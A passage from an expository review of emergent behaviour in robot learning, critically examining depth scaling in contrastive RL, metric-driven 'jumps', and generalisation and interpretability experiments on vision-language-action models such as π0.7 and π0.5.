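To train the critic, the computer draws a batch of past moments. For each moment $i$, the correct goal $g_i$ is a state that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and the wrong goals come from other attempts. Training reduces

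$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the critic gives to the correct goal, so the task is like a multiple-choice question about where the robot went next. If the correct goal is at a distance of 1 and two wrong ones are at 2 and 3, the critic gives the correct goal a probability of 67%. If training moves the correct goal to 0.5, the probability rises to 77%.

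The policy $\pi$ learns at the same time, by choosing actions that the critic scores highly for the current goal:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,g)}\left[f(s,a,g)\right]$$

This procedure trains the robot to reach goals, but no reward or demonstration specifies a gait or a route. The way the robot reaches a goal can therefore be emergent, although reaching it is not.

### Results from 4 to 1,024 layers

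The layers come in blocks of four, and each block adds its output $F_i(h_i)$ to its input $h_i$ instead of replacing it:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

These shortcuts, called residual connections, make very deep networks easier to train. The policy and the critic's two networks normally have the same depth. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot (or the object it is moving) spends near the goal. The table gives the average and standard error over five seeds for an arm, the four-legged ant and a humanoid.

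| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 ± 4 | 219 ± 15 |
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 ± 33 | 762 ± 30 |
| Arm, pushing (hard) | 171 ± 11 | 410 ± 13 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 ± 4.1 | 286 ± 36 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 ± 0.7 | 61 ± 18 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 ± 20 | 441 ± 25 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 ± 8 | 387 ± 21 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 ± 1.3 | 649 ± 19 |
| Humanoid, U-maze | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 159 ± 33 |
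| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 59 ± 21 |

Deeper networks did better on every task, but some of the ratios in the paper make the effect look larger than it was. The humanoid's score in the big maze rose 1,051-fold only because it started near zero, and even after that increase the humanoid spent just 6% of its time near the goal.

The paper reports the jump at 8 layers for the ant's big maze and at 64 for the humanoid's U-maze. Between 4 and 64 layers, the researchers tested only 8, 16 and 32, so a jump "at 64" could lie anywhere between 33 and 64. A steep but smooth rise over that range would look the same. Training networks of 40, 48 and 56 layers would show how sharp the rise is.

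In the U-maze, scores kept improving at 256 and 1,024 layers. In the largest run, the researchers kept only the policy at 512 layers, because its training became unstable at 1,024. Training at the greatest depth took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

As the networks get deeper, the humanoid's behaviour changes more strikingly than its scores. With a 4-layer network, it collapses and throws itself towards the goal, and with 16 layers it walks upright. In the U-maze, where a wall blocks the direct path, the humanoid struggles and falls with 64 layers. With 256, it folds forward and levers itself over the wall, or sits on the wall and wriggles across. Nobody rewarded or demonstrated these movements, so they are emergent in the strict sense.

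The evidence for these changes in behaviour is a few selected image sequences and videos. Wang and colleagues do not report how often a 256-layer humanoid vaults the wall, in how many runs it learned to, or whether any shallower network ever did. They used only three seeds for depths above 64. The images also seem to conflict with the scores, since Wang and colleagues call 64 layers the critical depth for the U-maze but show a 64-layer humanoid failing there. Both can be true if that humanoid succeeds on some attempts. In that case, the jump in the score at 64 layers and the vault at 256 are separate changes, and the paper does not show how the 64-layer humanoid gets past the wall when it succeeds.

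A lucky seed probably doesn't explain the score at 64 layers. If even one of the five runs had scored zero, the standard error would have been at least a quarter of the average, or about 40. The reported standard error is 33, so every run must have had some success.

With this design, contrastive RL produced walking on this task at 16 layers but not at 4. Walking does not need 16 layers in general, since linear policies can make a simulated humanoid walk when they are rewarded for moving forward.

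### Depth, width and parameter count

Parameter count grows with the square of a network's width but only in proportion to its depth, although the paper states the reverse. A deeper network can therefore easily have fewer parameters than a shallower, wider one.

Wang and colleagues compared the effects of width and depth on three tasks. Widening a 4-layer network helped, but even with 2,048 units per layer it did worse than a network with 8 layers of 256 units. The wide network has about $4 \times 2048^2 \approx 17$ million weights between its units, and the deeper one about $8 \times 256^2 \approx 0.5$ million. The paper gives 35 million parameters for the wide network, which seems to be the total for two such networks, while the 2 million it gives for 32 layers of 256 units is for only one.

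A network with about a thirtieth of the weights therefore performed better, which rules out parameter count as the cause of the improvement. Depth alone is not enough either. Deeper networks performed much worse when the researchers removed the step that keeps each layer's signals within a standard range, or replaced the smooth activation function with a more common one.

The effect of depth also depends on which network is deeper. A deeper critic helped most in the easy pushing task, a deeper policy helped most in the ant's big maze, and the humanoid needed both. Because the finished policy runs without the critic, any benefit from a deeper critic must come from better learning.

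Researchers could test whether a shallow policy can perform the vault by training a 4-layer policy to copy the 256-layer one, much as Eschmann and colleagues trained a tiny network to copy a thousand drone policies. If the copy cleared the wall, the humanoid would need depth to discover the vault but not to perform it.

### Better data or a better learner

A deep network might do better because it explores more widely and so collects better data, or because it learns more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once. A "collector" controlled the robot and stored its experience, while two learners, one deep and one shallow, trained only on that stored experience.

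When the collector had 32 layers, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one on all three tasks. Since both had the same data, the deep network must have been better at learning from it. When the collector had only 4 layers, both learners did badly, so a deep network cannot make up for data that covers too little of the maze. This experiment gives the paper's strongest evidence about why depth helps, because it changes one factor at a time. However, the deep learner may have had an advantage because the deep collector's behaviour was probably closer to its own.

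The two effects could reinforce each other and turn a small difference into a large one. A slightly better policy gets a little further into the maze, which gives the critic better data, which improves the policy again. Just below some depth this cycle might never start, and just above it the robot might solve the task. Wang and colleagues describe exploration and learning capacity as working together but do not test whether this causes the jumps. They could test it by training learners of every depth on data from the same deep collector. If scores then rose smoothly with depth, the cycle would be a likely cause of the jumps.

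The paper also maps the values that critics of different depths learned in the U4 maze, where the ant must first move away from the goal to get around a wall. A 4-layer critic gave high values to places near the start, which are close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of the wall. A 64-layer critic gave its highest values at the goal, with values tapering off along the inside of the route. The researchers conclude that depth lets the network capture the layout of the maze.

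However, each critic learned from its own robot's experience. The shallow network's ant spent an average of only 11 steps near the goal, so its critic had few examples of the route around the wall. The map may reflect the network's training data as much as what it could represent. This could be checked by training a shallow critic on a deep network's data, as in the collector experiment, and then mapping it. As with the football robot's critic, even an accurate map would not show what guides the policy.

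In another test, the researchers trained the ant in a simpler U-maze with goals at most 3 units from the start, then gave it goals up to about 6 units away. The 4-layer network could reach only the nearest new goal, 4 units away. The 16-layer network had moderate success, and the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest goal. The researchers suggest that deeper networks partly "stitch" short journeys into longer ones. However, contrastive RL learns from every place the robot reaches, and in 1,000 steps a robot can wander well past a goal 3 units away. The paper states that no start-goal pair from the test appeared in training, but if the 3-unit limit applied only to the goals the ant received, a deeper network might have done better simply because its ant wandered further.

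Nobody has tested which of the 256 layers the vault depends on. The later blocks of the critic generally add less to the signal than the earlier ones, though this pattern is weaker in the policy. Residual connections make blocks easy to remove, because the signal can still pass around them. Removing blocks one at a time from a policy that vaults would show whether the vault disappears before ordinary walking does.

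### Methods that gained little from depth

Most RL methods for robots train the critic by temporal-difference (TD) learning. The critic $Q$ learns to match the reward $r$ just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Wang and colleagues tried three such methods, including soft actor-critic (SAC). None improved beyond 4 layers, and some got worse. Yet in both humanoid mazes, SAC with an ordinary-sized network scored at least as well as contrastive RL with 64 layers. The humanoid can therefore reach goals in the U-maze without a very deep network, and the jump at 64 layers reflects both how hard the task is and how contrastive RL learns it.

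A plausible reason for the difference is that every change to a TD critic also changes the estimates it is trained to match. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged TD critics on two hard simulated running tasks, with eight seeds each. Ordinary critics got worse as they grew, even with residual connections and other good design choices. When the researchers removed 60% of the connections and kept changing which ones remained, larger critics performed much better. Their full method, which also treats the other parts of the network differently, scaled to 362 million parameters. Large networks can therefore work with TD learning, but they need to be trained differently. The paper reports higher scores but no new kind of movement.

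Smaller changes in depth have produced similar results. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) describes a U-shaped critic tested on 13 simulated control tasks. Performance dropped when the researchers made the critic shallower than its standard design, and hardly changed when they made it deeper.

Contrastive RL itself gained little from depth when it learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Between 4 and 64 layers, performance fell sharply in two of three tasks and rose slightly in the other. This fits the idea that much of the benefit of depth comes from collecting better data. It fits less well with the collector experiment, where a deep learner did better on data it had not collected. One difference is that the collector in that experiment kept improving and supplying new data.

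### Thresholds that move

If a behaviour needed a certain depth, it should still need that depth under a different training method. Three papers from 2026 report that shallower networks can match deeper ones.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, changed the shortcuts. In a standard residual network, each block receives the running total of everything before it. In theirs, block $j$ receives a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier blocks, and training sets the weights $p_{ij}$:

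$$x_j = \sum_{i<j} p_{ij}\, f_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i<j} p_{ij} = 1$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the output of block $i$, and $f_0(x)$ is the original input. A 16-layer network of this kind has very few extra weights, and it matched or beat a standard 64-layer one on four of the tasks from Wang and colleagues, including the humanoid without a maze and the ant's big maze.

The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect such an effect. For a simplified three-layer network without activation functions, they prove that one shortcut across the first two layers makes the training error shrink exponentially. With a shortcut across only the first layer, the error from some starting points can shrink no faster than $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. Networks of the same size can thus learn at very different speeds, and because the robot experiments all stopped at 100 million steps, some of the 16-layer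 network's success may reflect faster learning rather than a better final result.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the multiple-choice exercise. Their critic estimates the time $T$ until the robot reaches the goal, using methods that statisticians developed to study survival times:

$$Q(s,a) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(T > t)$$

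$\Pr(T > t)$ is the probability that the robot has still not arrived after $t$ steps, so actions that lead to early arrival have a higher value. Across four seeds, the method with 32 layers did substantially better than 64-layer contrastive RL on 7 of 12 tasks. On the easy pushing task, it came close to the best possible score with 4 layers, while contrastive RL needed 16 layers for a comparable result. The methods performed similarly in the two humanoid mazes.

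Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, kept contrastive RL but had the policy choose three actions at once and the critic judge them together. A sequence of actions gives more information than a single one about where the robot is heading. In the ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer network trained this way matched a 16-layer network that chose one action at a time. On the humanoid without a maze, the change helped or made no difference at every depth from 2 to 16, and greater depth still improved performance.

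| Method | Task | Depth | Depth of standard contrastive RL with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shortcuts | Humanoid, ant's big maze, two arm tasks | 16 | 64 |
| Survival RL | Arm, pushing (easy) | 4 | 16 |
| Three actions at a time | Ant, hardest maze | 2 | 16 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ant's hardest maze gained the least from depth of the ten tasks that Wang and colleagues tested. The score there less than doubled between 4 and 64 layers. A method that improves the score moderately could match that gain without providing whatever depth contributes on the other tasks.

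Across the three papers, the critical depth depends on the shortcuts, the critic's training and the number of actions chosen at a time, so it is hard to regard it as a property of the task. But the papers compare scores, and none reports whether a shallower network learned to vault the U-maze wall, so the depth threshold for the original paper's most memorable behaviour remains untested.

### Can the score create the jump?

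Counting only complete successes can make steady improvement look sudden, as with the row of ten hurdles, and a longer sequence sharpens the effect. A robot that succeeds at each of 50 steps with probability $p$ completes them all with probability $p^{50}$:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about language models in 2023, separately from the work on grid cells. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their examples showed sharp jumps when answers were scored on an exact match, but smooth improvement when they were scored on the probability of each word or part of a word.

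A pass mark can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying ability that grows slowly with network size $s$, while the test records only whether it exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$z_s = a\log s + b, \qquad A_s = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_s > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The recorded result $A_s$ jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing sudden happens to $z_s$.

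The objection can still apply to Wang and colleagues' measure, time near the goal. Although it can take any value from 0 to 1,000, it stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal, and in a maze the robot has to get past every corner first. An ant that improved from clearing one corner out of four to clearing three would still score zero.

For the humanoid, staying at the goal matters as much as arriving. Suppose it arrives with $n$ steps left and has a fixed chance $h$ of falling at each step. Its expected time at the goal is

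$$\frac{1 - (1-h)^n}{h}$$

With 800 steps left, a 10% chance of falling at each step gives a score of 10, a 1% chance gives 100, and a 0.1% chance gives about 550. If each doubling of depth made falls a few times rarer, the score would stay low for several doublings and then rise sharply. These chances are invented, but the resulting scores are not far from the humanoid's real scores of 12.6 at 4 layers and 649 at 64.

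Survival RL provides direct evidence that the measured effect of depth depends on the choice of score. In the basic version, the critic counts the goal as reached after a single step there. The humanoid touched the goal in fewer than 40% of attempts with 4 layers and in 100% with 32 layers, but its time at the goal stayed negligible at every depth because it lunged at the target and fell. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues trained the critic to require 32 consecutive steps at the goal, the humanoid learned to slow down and balance, and both measures rose with depth.

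The humanoid with 4 layers in the original experiments also threw itself at the goal, so it may have reached the goal fairly often despite its low score. Wang and colleagues could check by plotting other measures against depth, such as the share of attempts that reach the goal, the closest distance to it in each attempt, and the time before the first fall. If these changed smoothly at the depths where time at the goal jumps, the jump would be a result of the scoring.

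The metric objection does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a tipping point on two sets of exam questions for language models, and it remained under two smoother measures. The tipping point came when training error fell below a certain level, not at a certain model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that smoother measures remove only some jumps. The split between successful and failed seeds that Zhao and colleagues found is one kind that remains. With three seeds per depth, a change from one success to two would look like a large jump in the average.

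If humanoids with 256-layer networks regularly vault the wall and those with shallower networks never do, the difference in behaviour is real and not a product of how performance is scored. But vaults might instead become more common gradually, appearing in a few attempts at 64 layers, more at 128 and most at 256. The researchers could settle this by counting how often each network vaults, using policies they have already trained.

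A stronger case would also link the jump to a change inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined language models of five sizes, with ten random starts each. Abilities appeared suddenly during training, when a network learned which earlier words to draw on for the task (its attention patterns). Nobody has identified an equivalent for a walking or vaulting humanoid.

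### Smooth gains in games and on a humanoid robot

With a suitable score, progress in RL can be predictable. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games with different amounts of computation. The average game score did not rise smoothly enough to predict. They replaced it with a version of the Elo rating used in chess, in which two agents play the same set of levels separately and whichever scores higher on a level wins it. The best rating for an amount of computation $C$ then followed a straight line:

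$$\text{Elo}^*(C) = d\,\log_{10} C + a$$

The slope $d$ was 241 in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times as much computation would win about four levels in five against its predecessor. The line, fitted to smaller experiments, predicted the results of experiments with up to a hundred times the computation.

In one of the games, the best network size for a given budget did not always increase with the budget. The results also don't rule out jumps caused by depth, because Zheng and colleagues changed only the width of their networks. Their rating would be easy to apply to the maze robots, though. Policies of different depths could try to reach the same goals from the same starts, and the one that got closer would win.

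The clearest scaling results for a real type of humanoid come from NVIDIA's *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which trained policies for the Unitree G1 to copy recorded human movements, including running, crawling and boxing. The team compared networks of 1.2, 16 and 42 million parameters in simulation, on kinds of movement absent from the training data. An attempt failed if the height of the hips, hands or feet differed from the recording by more than 25 centimetres.

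The smallest network copied 98.0% of the movements and the largest 99.6%, so the failure rate fell fivefold, from 2.0% to 0.4%. The average error in the position of body parts fell from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres. Luo and colleagues describe the improvement as steady, and found steady gains from more data and more computation too. They report the spread across six evaluations of each configuration, not across separately trained networks, so it does not show how much the results depend on the random seed used in training.

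These results do not contradict Wang and colleagues. A network that already succeeds 98% of the time cannot improve sharply, and the biggest jumps in the mazes came on tasks where the shallowest networks almost always failed. SONIC's policies were also trained differently. They copy demonstrated movements, with detailed feedback on every frame, so the movements are not emergent and the policies do not have to discover them by exploring. Three network sizes are also too few to locate a threshold. To look for one, Luo and colleagues would have to start with networks small enough to fail, perhaps the size of the OP3's football policy, which has about a seventh as many parameters as their smallest network.

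## Robot models with billions of parameters

SONIC's largest policy has 42 million parameters. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can have more than a hundred times as many, and most of those parameters come from a network first trained on images and text from the web. One example is π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) credit the model with several emergent capabilities, including folding shirts on a type of robot for which it had no folding data.

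### How a VLA is built and trained

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion of them form a vision-language model, which processes the camera images and the written instruction. Physical Intelligence started this part from Google's Gemma 3 instead of training it from scratch. The other 860 million form the action expert, a smaller network that uses the vision-language model's internal activity to produce movements.

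The action expert generates 50 actions at once, enough for one second of movement on most of the robots. It uses a method called flow matching, which turns random noise $\epsilon$ into a sequence of actions $a$ in $K$ steps:

$$a = \epsilon + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

At each step, the network calculates a correction $v_k$ from the partly finished actions, the images and the instruction. π0.7 takes five steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions, and the model then generates a new sequence from fresh images.

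VLAs learn mainly by imitation. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make recorded actions as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded sequence of actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ contains recent images and joint angles, and $C_t$ is the prompt. The formula includes no reward for finishing a task.

Developers usually either use reinforcement learning (RL) to fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA) that has already learned by imitation, or add recordings of RL-trained robots to the data that a VLA imitates. Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned earlier models with RL for tasks such as making espresso and building boxes, and π0.7 learned partly from recordings of that training. A trick that those earlier models discovered through RL is therefore a demonstrated behaviour for π0.7, not an emergent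 one.

The recordings used to train π0.7 include slow and failed attempts. To stop the model from copying these indiscriminately, its developers labelled the data with the attempt's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes.

### Bagging and folding on a new robot

Ai and colleagues use "emergent" for abilities that π0.7 shows on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, for which they collected no data. In one example, human operators had put shirts into a bag with a small two-armed robot, using one of its arms to hold the bag open. On a larger industrial arm, the UR5e, π0.7 instead picked up the shirt and put it in the bag with one arm. The researchers describe this as the discovery of a new strategy.

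However, the UR5e in this test had only one arm, so the model could not have copied the two-armed method. The model's training data also included data from other single-armed robots, so it had probably learned to pick things up and place them with one arm. Impressively, π0.7 completed the task without any examples of it on this robot, and performed much better than the company's earlier models.

Shirt folding required more precision. π0.7 had learned the task mostly from small two-armed robots, and the researchers tested it on a pair of UR5e arms. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas people operating the small robots often tilted the gripper. Its training data included the two UR5e arms doing other tasks, so it may have learned vertical grips from those. The grip could also have come from a separate image-generating model of 14 billion parameters, which can supply π0.7 with images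 of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

With these generated images, π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of trials. Ten expert operators, who had never folded shirts with the UR5e arms, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs. Each operator made three attempts, but 30 attempts cannot give exactly 80.6%, so the count may have differed slightly. With about 30 trials, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so the match is less exact than it looks. The operators were also working by remote control on a robot that the researchers describe as hard to control precisely, so the result does not show how π0.7 compares with people folding shirts by hand.

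For longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person had to talk the robot through each step. The researchers then used those instructions to train a second model to prompt π0.7 automatically, which worked about as well as the live coaching.

### What the training data contributed

Two experiments changed the data directly. In the first, Ai and colleagues ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without the labels. With labels, performance kept improving as they added data, even though the average quality fell. Without labels, adding poorer recordings could make the model worse.

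The other experiment tested short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected data. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance much more than removing a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of data, so variety must have mattered. Variety could have helped π0.7 combine skills in new ways, but the varied portion could also have contained close matches to the test tasks.

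Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot settle this, because their dataset is so large that related skills may appear in it under another label or as part of another task. They suggest that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has seen, and argue that this is the essence of generalisation. Remixing may be enough for a user who wants a robot to operate an air fryer, but researchers can call a behaviour emergent in the strict sense only if they have checked that it was not demonstrated. They could start by searching the recordings for the most similar movements.

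π0.7 does not show that size produced these abilities either. The researchers report one network size, and the older models they compare it with also differ in training data and prompts. A fair test would train π0.7 at several sizes on the same data, with the same prompts.

### What RL adds

The clearest example of RL giving a VLA a new movement comes from *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, September 2025). The project took OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained by imitation, and trained it further in simulation, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing.

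In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. The demonstrations showed it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. After RL, the policy instead pushed the can across the table, a behaviour the researchers call "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut. The reward depended only on where the can ended up, so pushing was neither demonstrated nor specifically rewarded, which makes it emergent in the strict sense.

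RL may still have built on a movement the imitation-trained model already made. A clumsy attempt to grasp the can might occasionally nudge it into place, and the reward would make such nudges more common. This fits another finding from the project, that RL brought no improvement when the starting model never succeeded. Counting how often the model pushed the can before RL would show whether RL introduced the movement or made an existing one more frequent.

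The π0.7 experiments provide later, less direct evidence. When Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of robots acting on their own, including those from RL, performance fell on every task in that comparison, and speed was affected most. But this also removed failures and recordings from models not trained with RL, so the drop cannot be attributed to RL alone.

### Injecting one task into another

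None of these experiments examined a network's internal activity. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did so to find out whether VLAs respond to objects or replay memorised movements. They recorded a model's activity $H^A$ while it performed task A. They then wrote this activity into the same layers $\ell$ at each time step $t$, while the model faced the scene and instruction for task B:

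$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

The researchers reasoned that a model with a concept of the task would apply it to the new scene, while a model that had memorised movements would repeat the old path.

In simulation, π0.5, a 3-billion-parameter predecessor of π0.7, followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, did so in 52.1% of 720. The researchers also injected recorded activity into a version of π0.5 that controlled a real arm, after moving the relevant object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded spot and closed and then opened its gripper there, even if the spot was empty. The researchers conclude that VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", or movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

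This conclusion does not follow from the injections, because the method itself forces a replay. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at the positions of all 50 actions. Only a final conversion separates the last layer from the corrections $v_k$. Overwriting it therefore fixes the corrections at their values from task A, and the live camera images can no longer affect them. The output becomes

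$$\epsilon_B + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^A = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

which is task A's actions plus the difference between the two samples of random noise. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. When they copied the noise as well, the network reproduced the original actions exactly. They also copied the noise in the tests on the real arm.

The injection thus amounts to playing back recorded motor commands. Merel and colleagues came close to doing the same when they made their simulated rat spin. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would return to the old spot during the injection. On the real arm, π0.5 reached for the moved object when the researchers did not alter its activity.

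Their control experiments do not remove the problem. Injecting random activity of the same strength did not reproduce task A, but random motor commands would not have done so either. Fine-tuning π0.5 on a tenth of the data gave the same result, as expected if the method determines the outcome.

Results from half-strength injection are harder to dismiss, because half of the activity still comes from the live scene. In 34 of 35 such episodes, the movements matched task A better than task B. However, the blend could have pulled the arm off course early, to positions where the model had little training in continuing task B.

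### What the percentages measure

The 99.6% figure comes from comparing the direction of each action with the actions recorded in the two tasks, which is a lenient test. Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded time steps before injecting them in 54 episodes, and 87% still counted as following task A, although a shuffled recording cannot reproduce task A's path. When they compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 episodes, 87% were closer to task A. On the longest tasks, only 11 of 24 were.

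SmolVLA's 52.1% is an average of two interventions. Injecting activity into its action expert produced task A's behaviour 78.6% of the time, while injecting it into the vision-language model did so 25.6% of the time. The action expert's figure is the fairer one to compare with π0.5's, and it narrows the gap between the two models. The injection into SmolVLA was also weaker, because it replaced only part of each layer's output. The researchers suggest that SmolVLA resists injection because of how its two parts connect, but the weaker injection could also explain the difference.

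Tests that do not alter the network provide better evidence of memorised positions. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects from their usual places. Across its four sets of tasks, π0.5's success rates fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. The model therefore depends heavily on familiar layouts, but it does not necessarily store fixed coordinates, since it might find the object but fail to plan an unfamiliar reach.

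### When the scene outweighs the instruction

Grant and colleagues also tested how much VLAs rely on their instructions by replacing the instruction with an empty one in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The scene usually makes the task clear in LIBERO's "object" tasks, while the same scene allows several goals in its "goal" tasks.

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
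|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |

Without an instruction, most of the models often succeeded when the scene made the task clear, but hardly ever when it did not. SmolVLA was an exception, failing all 500 object episodes without an instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

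Linear probes identified the type of instruction from the models' internal activity with over 99% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the instruction is one of the inputs. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap between the information that vision-language-action models encode and the information that affects their actions. Imitation learning does little to train a model to use an instruction when the scene alone predicts the demonstrator's movements.

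π0.7 may be better in this respect. In its training data, robots put dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in a rubbish bin. When asked to do the reverse, it complied far more often than the earlier models. In another reversal, which required moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed the generated images to succeed.

### What earlier layers show

An injection near the input is more informative, because the later layers can still respond to the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words in scenes that allowed several goals. They calculated a single direction from the difference between activity under the real instruction and under the filler, then added it to the activity at the filler's positions in one early layer of the vision-language model.

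| Condition | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, direction for another task | 2 of 150 |
| Filler, direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |

The edit supplied a goal, and the rest of the network produced the movements. This is a real test of the network's internal signals, and it worked in some form on four of the five VLAs. Its scope is limited, because the model had already learned to do each task in that scene and the edit did not have to compete with a real instruction. The direction that selects a goal could also trigger a memorised path. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by moving the object and applying the same edit. If the arm went to the object's new position, the edit would have selected an object rather than a path.

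Grant and colleagues leave open whether π0.7's reported abilities come from combining skills or from memorising movements on a larger scale. This experiment would be a good way to find out.

### Splitting activity into features

Finding useful directions is difficult because a network can represent more quantities than a layer has units. Each unit then takes part in representing several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these quantities by describing the activity $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

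$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ different from } 0$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activity, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is its strength. Training finds directions that make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Grant and colleagues typically used four to eight times as many features as the layer had units, and allowed 64 features to be active at once.

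Ideally, each feature has one meaning. For example, the activity at one moment might be a constant plus 3 times a "moving down" feature and 2 times a "closing the gripper" feature. Researchers could then steer the robot by adding $3d_{\text{down}}$ to the original activity, which raises the 3 to 6. This leaves the rest of the activity unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

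A common check is to replace the activity with its reconstruction and see whether the robot still works. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran this check on π0.5 and on OpenVLA, the model from which OpenVLA-OFT derives. Together with Grant and colleagues' results, theirs show that a close numerical match can be badly misleading:

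| Network | What the autoencoder reconstructed | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Success before | Success after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 action expert | Average over 50 positions | Over 0.95 | 89.9% | 3.3% | Grant and colleagues |
| π0.5 action expert | Each position separately | About 0.98 | 89.9% | 81.3% | Grant and colleagues |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | Each position separately | 0.984 | 96.4% | 95.8% | Jin and colleagues |
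| OpenVLA, layer 16 | Each position separately | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% | Jin and colleagues |

The drop to 3.3% came from writing the same averaged activity into all 50 positions. These positions correspond to 50 successive actions, so averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, gripping it and letting go. The high $R^2$ probably measures how well the autoencoder reconstructed the average, which would explain why it did not indicate the problem.

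OpenVLA failed for another reason. It chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a tiny error can make it choose a different value. After such errors, the arm typically stopped moving, so the camera images stopped changing and the model remained stuck.

An autoencoder that fails a reconstruction test may still have useful features. When Grant and colleagues kept a model's original activity and added only the change produced by an edit, autoencoders trained on averages did little harm in some models. In OpenVLA-OFT, for example, this method raised success from 0% to 73% in the setting they tested. They did not report this comparison for π0.5.

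### Steering a VLA

Setting single units can make a simulated walking robot turn or crouch, and researchers have achieved similar effects in VLAs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did so without training an autoencoder. Part of each layer adds up fixed vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by the activity $f_i$ of one unit:

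$$\text{output} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Because the model was built from a language model, researchers can check which words each unit's vector makes more likely. Häon and colleagues grouped units whose vectors raised the probability of words such as "slow" or "up", then held each group's activity at a constant value.

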